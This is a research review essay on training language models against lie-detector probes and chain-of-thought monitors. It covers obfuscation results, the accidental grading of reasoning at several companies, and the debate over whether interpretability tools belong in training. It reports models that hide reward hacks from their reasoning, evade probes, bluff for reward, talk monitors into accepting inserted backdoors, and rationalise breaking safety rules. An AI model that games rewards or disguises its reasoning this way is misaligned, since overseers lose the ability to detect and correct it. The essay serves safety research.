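*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque and colleagues, adds a deception probe to reinforcement learning on tasks where a model can earn reward by cheating. The model receives a penalty for answers that the probe scores as deceptive. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, summarise that paper as finding that evasion can occur in this setting too, but that a strong enough KL penalty or a large enough weight on the probe's penalty prevents it.

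The role of the KL penalty is consistent with Cundy and Gleave's results. Their experiments, in which the detector either flags an answer or does not, have no equivalent of the probe weight. However, they found that many lies below the detector's threshold still scored much higher than truthful answers. A penalty that grows with the score would discourage these lies even when the detector does not flag them, which may be why a heavier weight helps.

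*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) goes further and passes gradients through the probes, with no other signal for honesty. As in Fel and colleagues' experiment, probes that stayed fixed while the model changed soon became unreliable. But when the probes kept learning after every model update, using the same labelled examples but the model's current activations, the model (Qwen3-14B) became more honest on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states elsewhere. A newly trained probe could still detect dishonesty about as well as before.

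This doesn't contradict the case for frozen readers in RLFR, where the network that the probe reads is frozen too.

The honesty result is probably somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose the final version of the model and to measure its honesty. They chose the version with the highest MASK score among those that kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability. In a parallel experiment on harmful requests, they used separate test prompts. That model rarely refused a harmful request and often reinterpreted it as a harmless one instead. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, which is safe but not quite what most developers would have intended.

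### Larger models and unfamiliar lies

Cundy and Gleave trained models with up to 8 billion parameters and found no clear effect of size. Increasing the size could help, because detectors work better on larger models, or hurt, because larger reward models may learn more about the lies that detectors miss. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters, adjusting the KL penalty so that all models moved about the same distance from their starting points.

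With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest, which is still high for such an accurate detector. The trend was clear whenever the detector caught at least 80% of lies, even when the largest model, which had few runs, was excluded. It arose partly because larger models were more honest before reinforcement learning began. In most of the experiments, the starting model's honesty affected the final result about as much as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did.

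Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a version that rejects every flagged answer without consulting an expensive labeller. It did about as well as the full procedure, with 10% to 20% undetected deception when the detector caught at least 90% of lies.

These results depend on having a detector trained on the right kind of data. The next table shows how many truthful answers get flagged by mistake when the detector catches 90% of lies:

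| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the task (DolusChat) | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Other datasets | 3.7% to 14% | 43% to 67% |

At the Qwen rates, expensive labellers would have to check about half of all truthful answers, which defeats the purpose. A detector trained on prewritten answers had a similar problem when applied to answers that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote itself. At the strictest settings, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones.

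A lie detector can also do worse on kinds of lie it wasn't trained on. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to recognise lies such as flattery, false claims of inability and false explanations of an answer. The detectors reached an AUC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. A developer who wanted to catch 90% of unfamiliar lies with such a detector would have to accept many false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend catching at least 90% of lies, which is easy on DolusChat but may not be achievable for lies that nobody anticipated.

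### Deception that nobody wrote in advance

In all the SOLiD experiments, the researchers supplied the lies and simulated labellers who liked them. Every comparison pairs a lie with a truthful answer, and the prompt always contains the fact that the lie contradicts. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that reads the text would do better than a probe under these conditions. Probes should be most useful when the text alone doesn't reveal the lie, but SOLiD hasn't been tested in such cases. The researchers also haven't tested models that reason at length before answering, or measured how the training affects a model's other abilities.

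A better test is hard to design. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack clear examples of strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model that lies because its prompt describes a deceptive character may be playing a role. A model trained to give a wrong answer may do so by reflex, or may have come to believe it. Deception that arises naturally avoids some of these problems, but is often at least as hard to label. So nobody can currently check whether a detector that works on DolusChat also works on strategic deception.

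Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, come closer to natural deception, because in their experiments bluffing develops from the reward alone. In one task, a model judges whether a computer program has a bug. If it answers that there is one, it has to give an input, and it earns a reward of r if the program fails on that input. If it answers that the program is correct, it earns b without any check, so it can bluff by calling a buggy program correct and still earn b.

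If the model finds a working input in a share p of its attempts, and each one earns a reward r, honesty earns p × r on average. For one of Bottman and Oblomkov's models, p was 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b, the reward for bluffing, for honesty to earn as much. Across seven settings, the model never ended up mostly bluffing in runs where honesty earned more. When bluffing earned slightly more, some models still ended up honest, because training made them better at the honest task before bluffing could take over. A control experiment on a logic task shows that the checks mattered. Bottman and Oblomkov replaced them with random rewards of the same average size. When bluffing earned slightly more, all four models trained with real checks ended between 68% and 85% honest, while all four trained with random rewards collapsed into bluffing.

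The experiment used no lie detector in training. When honesty collapsed on an easier version of the logic task, a probe trained beforehand could still recover the right answer from the model's activations. This is encouraging for monitoring, but the probe had never been part of the training signal. Adding its score to the reward in this task would be a good next experiment, since a program can check every answer and the model bluffs without being given prewritten lies.

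## Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

A lie detector requires access to the model's activations and a set of labelled lies. Many language models also produce an explanation that requires neither, because they write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. For example, if a model has to fix a bug so that a program passes its tests, and its reasoning includes a plan to change the tests instead, a person or a second language model acting as a monitor can read that plan.

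*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Tomek Korbak, Yoshua Bengio and many others, recommends investing in monitors that read a model's reasoning, because they can look for signs that it intends to misbehave. It also warns that these monitors miss some misbehaviour and that the method may be fragile. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. A model that can work out a shortcut without writing it down may leave it out of its reasoning, or give an acceptable-sounding reason for it.

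If a monitor can detect bad plans, developers can lower the reward whenever it finds one. Google accidentally did something close to this.

### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google published a safety report on its language model Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

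- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Characteristics associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Hacking became more common in the solutions, even though mentions of it in the reasoning fell by more than half. A developer who searched only the reasoning would probably have concluded that the penalty was working.

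The figures also give a rough idea of how many hacks became silent. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and that their number grew by the same 26% as the characteristics associated with them:

| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent hacks quadrupled, while the number of hacks that the model mentioned fell by about 10%. Hacking words fell much more, by 61%, perhaps because the model wrote less about each hack. It may also have stopped writing about shortcuts it considered and rejected, in which case the penalty removed evidence of good behaviour too. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end of training, so a monitor would have had some use.

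Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning, and there the model mentioned hacking about equally often throughout training. This is good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, although it comes from a single pair of runs. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because ordinary training can increase hacking by itself, as it did in Fel and colleagues' number puzzles.

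### Why a model might go silent instead of stopping

A penalty for shortcuts can encourage a model to take them without mentioning them in its reasoning. Suppose a shortcut always passes the tests and earns a reward of 1, while an honest attempt passes 60% of the time. A grader subtracts 0.5 whenever it detects a shortcut, and it detects 90% of the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions but only 30% of those it doesn't.

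| Behaviour | Grader reads reasoning and solution | Grader reads only the solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest attempt | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shortcut mentioned in the reasoning | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Silent shortcut | 0.85 | 0.85 |

When the grader reads the reasoning, the model gets more reward for an honest solution than for a shortcut it mentions in its reasoning, but it gets the most reward for a shortcut it doesn't mention. When the grader reads only the solution, the model still has an incentive to take shortcuts, but no incentive to hide them. To make honest solutions get the most reward in that case, the developer would need a better check of the solutions or a penalty above 1.33.

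In RLFR, the graded text was part of the answer, so the model could avoid a low score only by changing what it told the user. Reasoning is a means to an answer, so a model can drop a sentence from it without losing task reward if it can still do the task without writing that sentence. On a hard task, it may need to write down its plan, in which case hiding the plan would reduce that reward.

OpenAI had deliberately tested such a penalty in March 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks and based part of its reward on a monitor's verdict on its reasoning. This helped at first, but with more training the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) cites the study as evidence that any optimisation pressure against written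 reasoning may lead to obfuscation.

Honesty also rose and then fell in the toy calculation for lie detectors, so an early improvement is weak evidence that such a penalty is safe. Developers would have to keep checking the solutions themselves throughout training.

### Company policies and further accidents

Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI also avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to Traders Union's *OpenAI discloses accidental chain of thought grading affecting released AI models*. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Monitorability is how much people can tell about a model's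 actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

These policies prevent the developer from using the monitor's verdicts to train the cheating away directly, but people can still read the flagged reasoning and correct the task. RICE's developers did something similar when an explanation led them to a flaw in the reward for their malware agent.

Companies have nevertheless exposed reasoning to graders by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's account of one such case. During part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, the language models that graded the attempts could see the reasoning. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts by GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of these models. OpenAI discovered the problem after building a system that scans training runs for it. Redwood Research adds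 that Anthropic had exposed reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI concluded that the accident probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. It gave three kinds of evidence:

1. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores.
2. The models' scores on a test of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also reran the training and found no effect on the score.
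3. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately applied pressure to reasoning, and the properties it measured didn't change substantially. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

Redwood Research mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare admissions. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only then. The penalty would then apply to 1.5% × 0.1% of attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire, while its average grades and its monitorability score hardly changed. Redwood Research puts the chance that the accident suppressed mentions of such goals, or of something similarly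 worrying, at perhaps 3%.

Even a weak influence could matter because the training runs are so large. OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the grader's scores. If the run used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood Research guesses, 1% of the affected 1.5% of the run would be 1.5 billion tokens. That could plausibly be more reinforcement learning than in almost any study of how quickly pressure damages written reasoning. OpenAI's experiments partly address this objection, but they tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and rare admissions may respond differently.

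Redwood Research also distinguishes hidden goals from hidden actions. A model that had stopped mentioning a desire for power would probably still reveal a harmful action in its reasoning while planning it, so a monitor could catch the action. But researchers would have lost an early sign that something was wrong with the model, and later models trained on its outputs might inherit the problem.

The Google and OpenAI results are compatible. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, which the model openly discussed, so its reasoning could strongly affect its reward. The reasoning apparently had little effect on the scores from OpenAI's grader. The share of episodes scored with the reasoning visible is therefore a poor measure of the damage, and Anthropic's 8% is hard to interpret without knowing how much the reasoning changed the scores.

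### Pressure from rewarding answers

Keeping graders away from the reasoning doesn't remove all pressure on it. In a simple policy-gradient method, the model writes some reasoning z and then an answer o, and training changes its weights in proportion to

(reward − average reward) × gradient of [log π(z) + log π(o | z)]

Here π(z) is the probability of the reasoning, and π(o | z) is the probability of the answer given that reasoning. The reward multiplies both terms, even if it depends only on the answer, so training makes reasoning that tends to precede well-rewarded answers more common, whether or not anyone has read it.

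*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) considers agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations earn more reward on average than compliance, training can favour treating safety rules as obstacles to get around. A similar analysis shows that training can favour motivated reasoning even if the reward doesn't evaluate the reasoning directly.

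In the example above, suppose the grader reads only the solution. Sometimes the model concludes that the rule against changing tests applies, and makes an honest attempt that scores 0.60. At other times it concludes that the rule doesn't apply, and takes a shortcut that scores 0.85. Training makes the second conclusion more common because it leads to a higher score. A monitor that looks for admissions of cheating may then find none, because the reasoning presents the shortcut as legitimate. This analysis of incentives shows what training could favour, but not how often it happens.

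Rewarding answers can also change the style of the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A model that learns to write clean-looking answers may start writing clean-looking reasoning too. Researchers have observed this effect, which Redwood Research calls spillover. Redwood suspects that spillover and training on the outputs of earlier models may well do more damage than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading of reasoning. It therefore thinks companies and activists could focus too much on preventing direct training on reasoning.

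In Google's second run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant with the reasoning hidden, whereas they fell by 61% when the penalty covered the reasoning. On this measure, spillover was negligible compared with direct pressure. The run was small, though, and counting words wouldn't reveal a shift towards motivated reasoning. The result supports the policy against direct penalties, but it can't show that the policy would be enough for a much larger run.

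OpenAI's November 2026 study covers more of the training process, using two indirect measures. One is how well a model solves problems without writing reasoning, since a model that doesn't need to write down a plan can more easily leave it out. The other is controllability, or how well a model can shape its reasoning text on request. OpenAI found that models that predicted text better before reinforcement learning also solved problems better without written reasoning, as did models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability.

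OpenAI's findings were still reassuring in March 2026, when its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported low controllability across leading reasoning models. According to the November study, models are likely to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Both measures are imperfect, as OpenAI acknowledges, and a model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use this ability to hide anything.

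The trend isn't uniform across companies either. According to Cheng, Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and nobody noticed when it came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet. The comparison doesn't show why, and Google's accidental penalty can't be assumed to explain it, since that run wasn't part of any production model.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

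If some pressure on reasoning is unavoidable, developers could try adding pressure in the opposite direction. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour, so the model isn't trained to satisfy a particular monitor.

The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a model gives two answers equally often and its reasoning always reveals which one is coming, the reasoning carries one bit of information. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* had proposed a reward of this kind in February 2026, and split the information into two parts:

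I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

X is the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output. Y is the property that a monitor checks, such as whether the output cheats. Training rewards the left side, and the monitor needs the first term on the right.

The reward can rise even as the reasoning loses information the monitor needs. For example, the reasoning might start with three bits of information, including one about cheating, and end with five bits, none about cheating. The paper shows that no property becomes harder to monitor if training never removes relevant information from the reasoning. It describes this assumption as reasonable, but only experiments can check whether training behaves this way.

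Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three kinds of model with damaged reasoning: one that had learned to compress its reasoning, one that had learned to evade a monitor, and one that had been fine-tuned on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also reports that, in undamaged models, the method made unsafe behaviour easier to predict on three benchmarks, both for monitors reading the reasoning and for probes reading the activations.

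The compressed model shows that training pressure on reasoning can make monitoring harder even when it isn't aimed at misbehaviour. Developers have ordinary reasons to want shorter reasoning, such as removing the padding that Parekh and Goyal penalised, but such a penalty could also remove sentences that a monitor needs.

Reasoning can be informative about a model's output and still explain it poorly. If a model wrote its answer in the first line and then made up a justification, the text would predict the output perfectly. Motivated reasoning would also be predictive, since a model that argues a rule doesn't apply is likely to break it. That is enough for a monitor that only has to predict the violation, but the stated reason may have little to do with why the model breaks the rule.

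## Should interpretability tools be kept out of training?

OpenAI and Google avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that, all else equal, companies avoid training reasoning to "look nice". Researchers disagree about whether there should be a similar rule for activations, which would forbid RLFR and most of the other probe-based rewards.

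### The case for keeping them out

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that training against a detector of bad thoughts rewards better thoughts, but also bad thoughts that are harder to detect: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz turned this argument into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). His rule is that if an AI produces an output X by some method M, and people examine M with a technique T, developers should train on X and never on M or T, because T is how they find out that the model is misbehaving.

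Mowshowitz also explains why such training can seem to work at first, as it did in OpenAI's experiment with penalised reasoning. Fooling the monitor is harder to learn than behaving well, so the model learns to do it only under heavier pressure.

The rule is difficult to follow because a monitor may influence training even if its verdicts never enter the reward. If a developer uses the verdicts to find and fix loopholes in the training tasks, the loopholes that the monitor misses stay open, and further training may favour them. OpenAI raised this possibility in its March 2025 paper but had found no evidence of it. Mowshowitz considers any use of the monitor's information a form of pressure, which makes the rule partly a matter of degree.

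### What a held-out check is worth

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises Matt MacDermott's numerical example of why testing with a detector differs from training on one. Suppose 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend, and a detector passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones pass, so a developer who discards the failures ends up with an aligned model half the time. If the developer instead trains models to pass and the detector is easy to fool, they all pass and still only 10% are aligned.

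The example assumes that training on the test reforms nobody. One can relax this by supposing that training on test A raises the aligned share to 40%, and that there is a test B, just as accurate, whose errors are independent of A's:

| Use of the tests | Aligned share of passing models | Runs needed per passing model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter with A | 50% | 5.6 |
| Filter with A and B | 90% | 11 |
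| Train on A, no filter | 40% | 1 |
| Train on A, filter with B | 86% | 2.4 |
| Train on A, which also breaks B | 40% | 1 |

With these numbers, training on A must make more than half of the models aligned to beat filtering with A. This holds whether or not the developer also filters with B, because B multiplies the odds of alignment by nine in either case. But filtering with both tests takes eleven full training runs, which no company could afford for its largest models. Training on A and filtering with B is nearly as good and much cheaper, as long as B still works. If training on A breaks B as well, the developer would have done better to use A as a filter and nothing else.

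Researchers could run this comparison on small models. They would need a task on which some training runs produce models that cheat and others don't, and enough runs to compare filtering and training using the same total compute.

### The case for research

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied to the critics in February 2026. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes much of the reply. Nanda argues that all alignment training optimises a proxy for good behaviour, such as a person's rating of an answer, and that a model can learn to exploit any such proxy. In his view, developers who accept this risk when they train on a model's outputs need evidence before they forbid training on its internals.

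Rewards based on a model's internals may also make it possible to train for goals that rewards based on outputs can't specify. Nanda's examples are whether a model did something for the right reasons, and whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Two models can give the same honest answers in every test, even if one does so because it recognises tests. A reward based on answers can't favour the model that is honest for other reasons, but a reward based on activations might.

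Bronson Schoen objected that the comparison with outputs overlooks the held-out detector, a check that isn't used in training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning that led to it and the activations behind that reasoning, but one who trains on the activations and sees the bad behaviour disappear has nothing further back to check. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many tools. If linear probes stop working, non-linear probes may still work, as may activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

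Nanda also doubts that current tools are reliable enough to be worth protecting yet, having seen no trustworthy lie detector. But a probe that is too unreliable for an audit may also be a poor reward, which weakens this argument. Random errors in a reward average out over many attempts, but the agent will learn to exploit systematic ones.

Schoen and Nanda also disagree about the burden of proof. Schoen expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody has shown that it causes obfuscation. Nanda thinks outsiders could easily do that research, and that frontier companies are unlikely to use model internals in training soon because their training systems are hard to modify. Other researchers think a probe-based reward would take a few days to add. Their estimate is probably more accurate, since a standard reward model is already a language model with a linear read-out on its last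 layer, which is nearly a probe on a separate network.

### When giving up is easier than hiding

Some researchers oppose a general rule because they think the danger depends on whether a model can disguise the detected feature more easily than it can give up the misbehaviour. Consider an agent that resists being switched off because it can't achieve anything once it is off. Resistance helps with almost every goal, so it is hard to give up, while a linear probe measures only one direction in the activations and is easy to avoid. Training against that probe would probably teach the agent to hide its resistance. Inventing dates is useful for very little, so training against a probe for that habit would be more likely to remove it.

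williawa (2026), in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post from March, explains why training might start on the right side of this line. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a task, and an accurate probe flags 16 of them as reward hacking. Nearly all of the other 16 really are honest. Reinforcement learning strengthens differences that already exist between attempts, and here most of the difference in probe score comes from honesty, with very little from errors in the probe.

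This argument is stronger early in training than later. If the probe catches 95% of hacks and half of all attempts are hacks, honest attempts outnumber undetected hacks by 20 to 1. That ratio stays the same only if both earn the same reward. If an undetected hack earns 0.3 more, the formula used earlier for lie detectors gives a ratio of 20 × exp(−0.3/β), so the two are about equally common at β = 0.1. williawa also concedes that the reasoning probably fails for a superintelligence that deliberately works out how to subvert the probe.

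In *Steering RL Training*, ariaw and colleagues tested a probe-based penalty on programming problems where the model could tamper with its own tests. The penalty eliminated reward hacking in every run, although the probe was only about 80% accurate. A minority of runs showed signs of evasion, so they would be worth extending.

The best evidence that an easy alternative helps comes from concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), a paper that Nanda co-wrote. They used it on emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method has three steps:

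1. An automatic method, either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, finds directions in the model's activations.
2. The researchers look at the texts that activate each direction most and select the directions that represent unwanted concepts.
3. The model trains on the original data while the program removes these directions from its activations. Afterwards, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

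For a direction v of length 1, the removal turns the activations h into

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). The model can't use the unwanted concept to fit the training data, so it must fit the data another way. Misaligned answers became ten times rarer, and the model did as well as before on the task it was trained for.

The training data here didn't require the unwanted concept. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, and the ablation only had to make that the easier thing to learn. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), an essay by the company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, says that when the data do require a concept, removing its direction from the gradient eventually fails because the model finds another way to express it. Concept ablation fine-tuning is also supervised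 learning on fixed texts, so the model couldn't search for disguised forms of the concept that earn a higher reward.

In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe would miss, so an honest model could never earn full reward. The models learned to evade the probe. About 30% of the effect remained when Gupta and Jenner fed identical text to the original and trained models, so some of the evasion came from changed activations rather than different wording. Probes that used single tokens were vulnerable, while those that combined evidence from the whole text were robust.

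Adding monitors can make it harder for a model to disguise bad behavior. In an Anthropic experiment described in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was trained to insert subtle backdoors into code. When only its reasoning was monitored, the model learned to persuade the monitor that the backdoor was harmless. When a second monitor also checked the code, the model's reasoning no longer helped it succeed more often without alerting the reasoning monitor. This is encouraging, although a stronger model might still manage it.

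These experiments differ in too many ways to show how much the alternative matters. A cleaner test would keep the probe and penalty the same and vary only the difficulty of a single task, so that honest attempts succeed 90% of the time in one version and 5% in another. If the argument is right, evasion should rise steadily as honest success becomes rarer.

### Separating beliefs from desires

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) accepts the case against the straightforward way of training language models on interpretability tools. But Byrnes thinks the human brain does something similar without the same problem. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must read that belief and turn it into a reward signal. Yet people don't usually drop the belief to feel better.

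Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. Prediction errors correct beliefs, and rewards correct desires:

```
prediction errors ---> BELIEFS ---------> DESIRES ---> score of a plan
                          |                  ^
                          v                  |
                   interpretability -----> reward
                        tool
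```

The tool reads the agent's beliefs and influences the reward, but the reward doesn't change the beliefs. In a simplified model, Byrnes treats desires as a set of weights that turn beliefs about a plan into a score. Suppose an agent believes that a plan would deceive the user and finish the task, written as (1, 1). With weights of (0, 1), the plan scores 1. If the tool detects the deception and lowers the reward, the weights might become (−2, 1), which gives the plan a score of −1. The agent still knows that the plan is deceptive but no longer wants to carry it out. In an ordinary language model, the same weights hold both beliefs and desires, so training could instead change (1, 1) to something that the tool reads as (0, 1), meaning no deception.

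On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the agent can already think of two deceptive plans, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't. If it happens to try the second, it gets the reward and will repeat that plan more often. A plan that only partly avoids the alarm might earn some reward too, and the agent could improve it step by step. So separation prevents the reward from changing the beliefs that the tool reads, but the agent can still select plans that the tool misses. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the ordinary one, because the reward can't directly create a plan that avoids the alarm.

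People also evade their own reactions in less direct ways. Byrnes gives the example of people who find eye contact overwhelming and learn to avoid it. They may fully understand that someone is angry without having the immediate reaction that others have. Byrnes therefore presents the brain's version as worth studying, but not as robust.

The obvious difficulty is that language models have no separate store of desires. A commenter on Byrnes's post, who writes as "cloud", suggested creating one with gradient routing. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed this method to control which parts of a network learn from which data. Ordinary training works out how the loss depends on a unit v by adding up the effects through every later unit u that v feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies each of these effects by a number α that the researcher picks for each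 piece of data:

routed gradient at v = sum over u of [α × routed gradient at u × ∂u/∂v]

Setting α to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training. If v affects the loss by 0.3 through one unit and by 0.5 through another, the gradient is 0.8. Setting α to 0 on the second path reduces the gradient to 0.3. The network still computes its outputs as usual, so α affects only what it learns.

In their simplest demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could redraw 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so the second half lacked the information needed to redraw those digits.

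The method can also collect related material that nobody labelled. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single entry in the activations, but "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other related words also became associated with that entry. In a small reinforcement learning task, they trained an agent with separate modules for moving to two kinds of square, diamonds and ghosts. Removing the ghost module steered the agent towards diamonds, even when only 1% of the training data had labels.

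Byrnes's design requires the interpretability-based reward to update only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter admits that it isn't clear whether such parameters exist, or how to create them without making the model worse. Nobody knows how to label a piece of text as teaching a model only what to want, though digits and place names are easy to label. A first experiment could avoid language models and use an agent that already has a separate network for predicting its environment. Researchers would add a deception probe to the reward and compare versions of the agent in which the reward can and can't alter the prediction network. If Byrnes is right, a probe on the prediction network should stay accurate only when the reward can't alter that network, though both versions might learn some plans that don't trigger the probe.

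### Gradients, frozen probes and new probes

williawa ranks four designs from most to least dangerous: passing gradients through the probe, using the probe's score as a reward, doing the same with a frozen copy of the model, and separating beliefs from desires as Byrnes proposes. The mathematics supports at least the first step of this ranking. Suppose the reward R includes a probe's reading of the model that is being trained. The full gradient of the average reward then has two parts:

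average of [R × gradient of log π] + average of [gradient of R]

The first part makes well-rewarded text more likely. The second would change the activations behind a given text so that the probe's output changes, which is usually much easier than changing a behaviour. Standard policy-gradient methods compute only the first part. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues prove that these methods therefore put no direct pressure on the model to fool the probe with its activations. Fel and colleagues' results on number puzzles are consistent with this, since their probe became nearly useless only when gradients passed through it.

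Some critics suspect that reinforcement learning could still do more damage in the long run than training on gradients through a probe. Those gradients may teach the model to evade only that probe, while a model that has to find its own way to evade it might learn something that defeats many tools. Researchers could test this by training one model with each method until the probe's average score has fallen by the same amount, then testing both models with many tools that were not used in training.

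Nanda is more worried about probes that developers retrain regularly than about frozen ones. A model might escape a frozen probe by moving the information elsewhere, where a new probe could find it. If a retrained probe finds the information every time it moves, the model may end up with representations that no simple probe can read. The available results don't support this concern. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* updated its probes after every step, and a new probe still detected dishonesty afterwards. Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodic retraining made little difference to honesty. Neither result rules out trouble in longer runs. An experiment could vary the interval between retrainings from one step to the whole run, and test whether more frequent retraining means that finding the information afterwards takes a more complex probe.

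A tool can also stop working without being used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on programming tasks that the models could pass by writing the expected answer into the code. The reward included no probe, yet the AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The models had apparently come to treat this form of cheating as acceptable, as the share of their answers that endorsed it rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* also reports a similar problem, in which the effects of training on a model's answers spill over into its written reasoning.

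A new probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on examples of the cheating itself still detected it perfectly. Defenders of probe training often cite results like this one, but such a probe requires labelled examples of the misbehaviour, which a developer would have only if they already knew about the problem. In a better test, one team would train a model against a probe and record which misbehaviour survived. Another team, without being told what it was, would then try to find it with new probes trained on general examples of deception.

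### The dispute over Goodfire

Goodfire published McGrath's essay in February 2026, on the same day it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Developers ordinarily train a model, evaluate it, change something and try again, which McGrath compares to steering a bus by its rear-view mirror. Goodfire wants to watch what the model is learning from each example and intervene during training, an approach it calls intentional design.

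In the essay's example, training a model on mathematics solutions written in the style of a pirate makes it better at mathematics but also makes it talk like a pirate. A sparse autoencoder can split the training update into labelled parts, so a developer could keep the mathematics and drop the pirate style. Goodfire says it has algorithms that do this without the model learning the unwanted behaviour another way, because they avoid working against what the model learns from the data. Critics reply that the developer would have to understand every part, since anything training can't express through the labelled parts may end up in parts that nobody understands.

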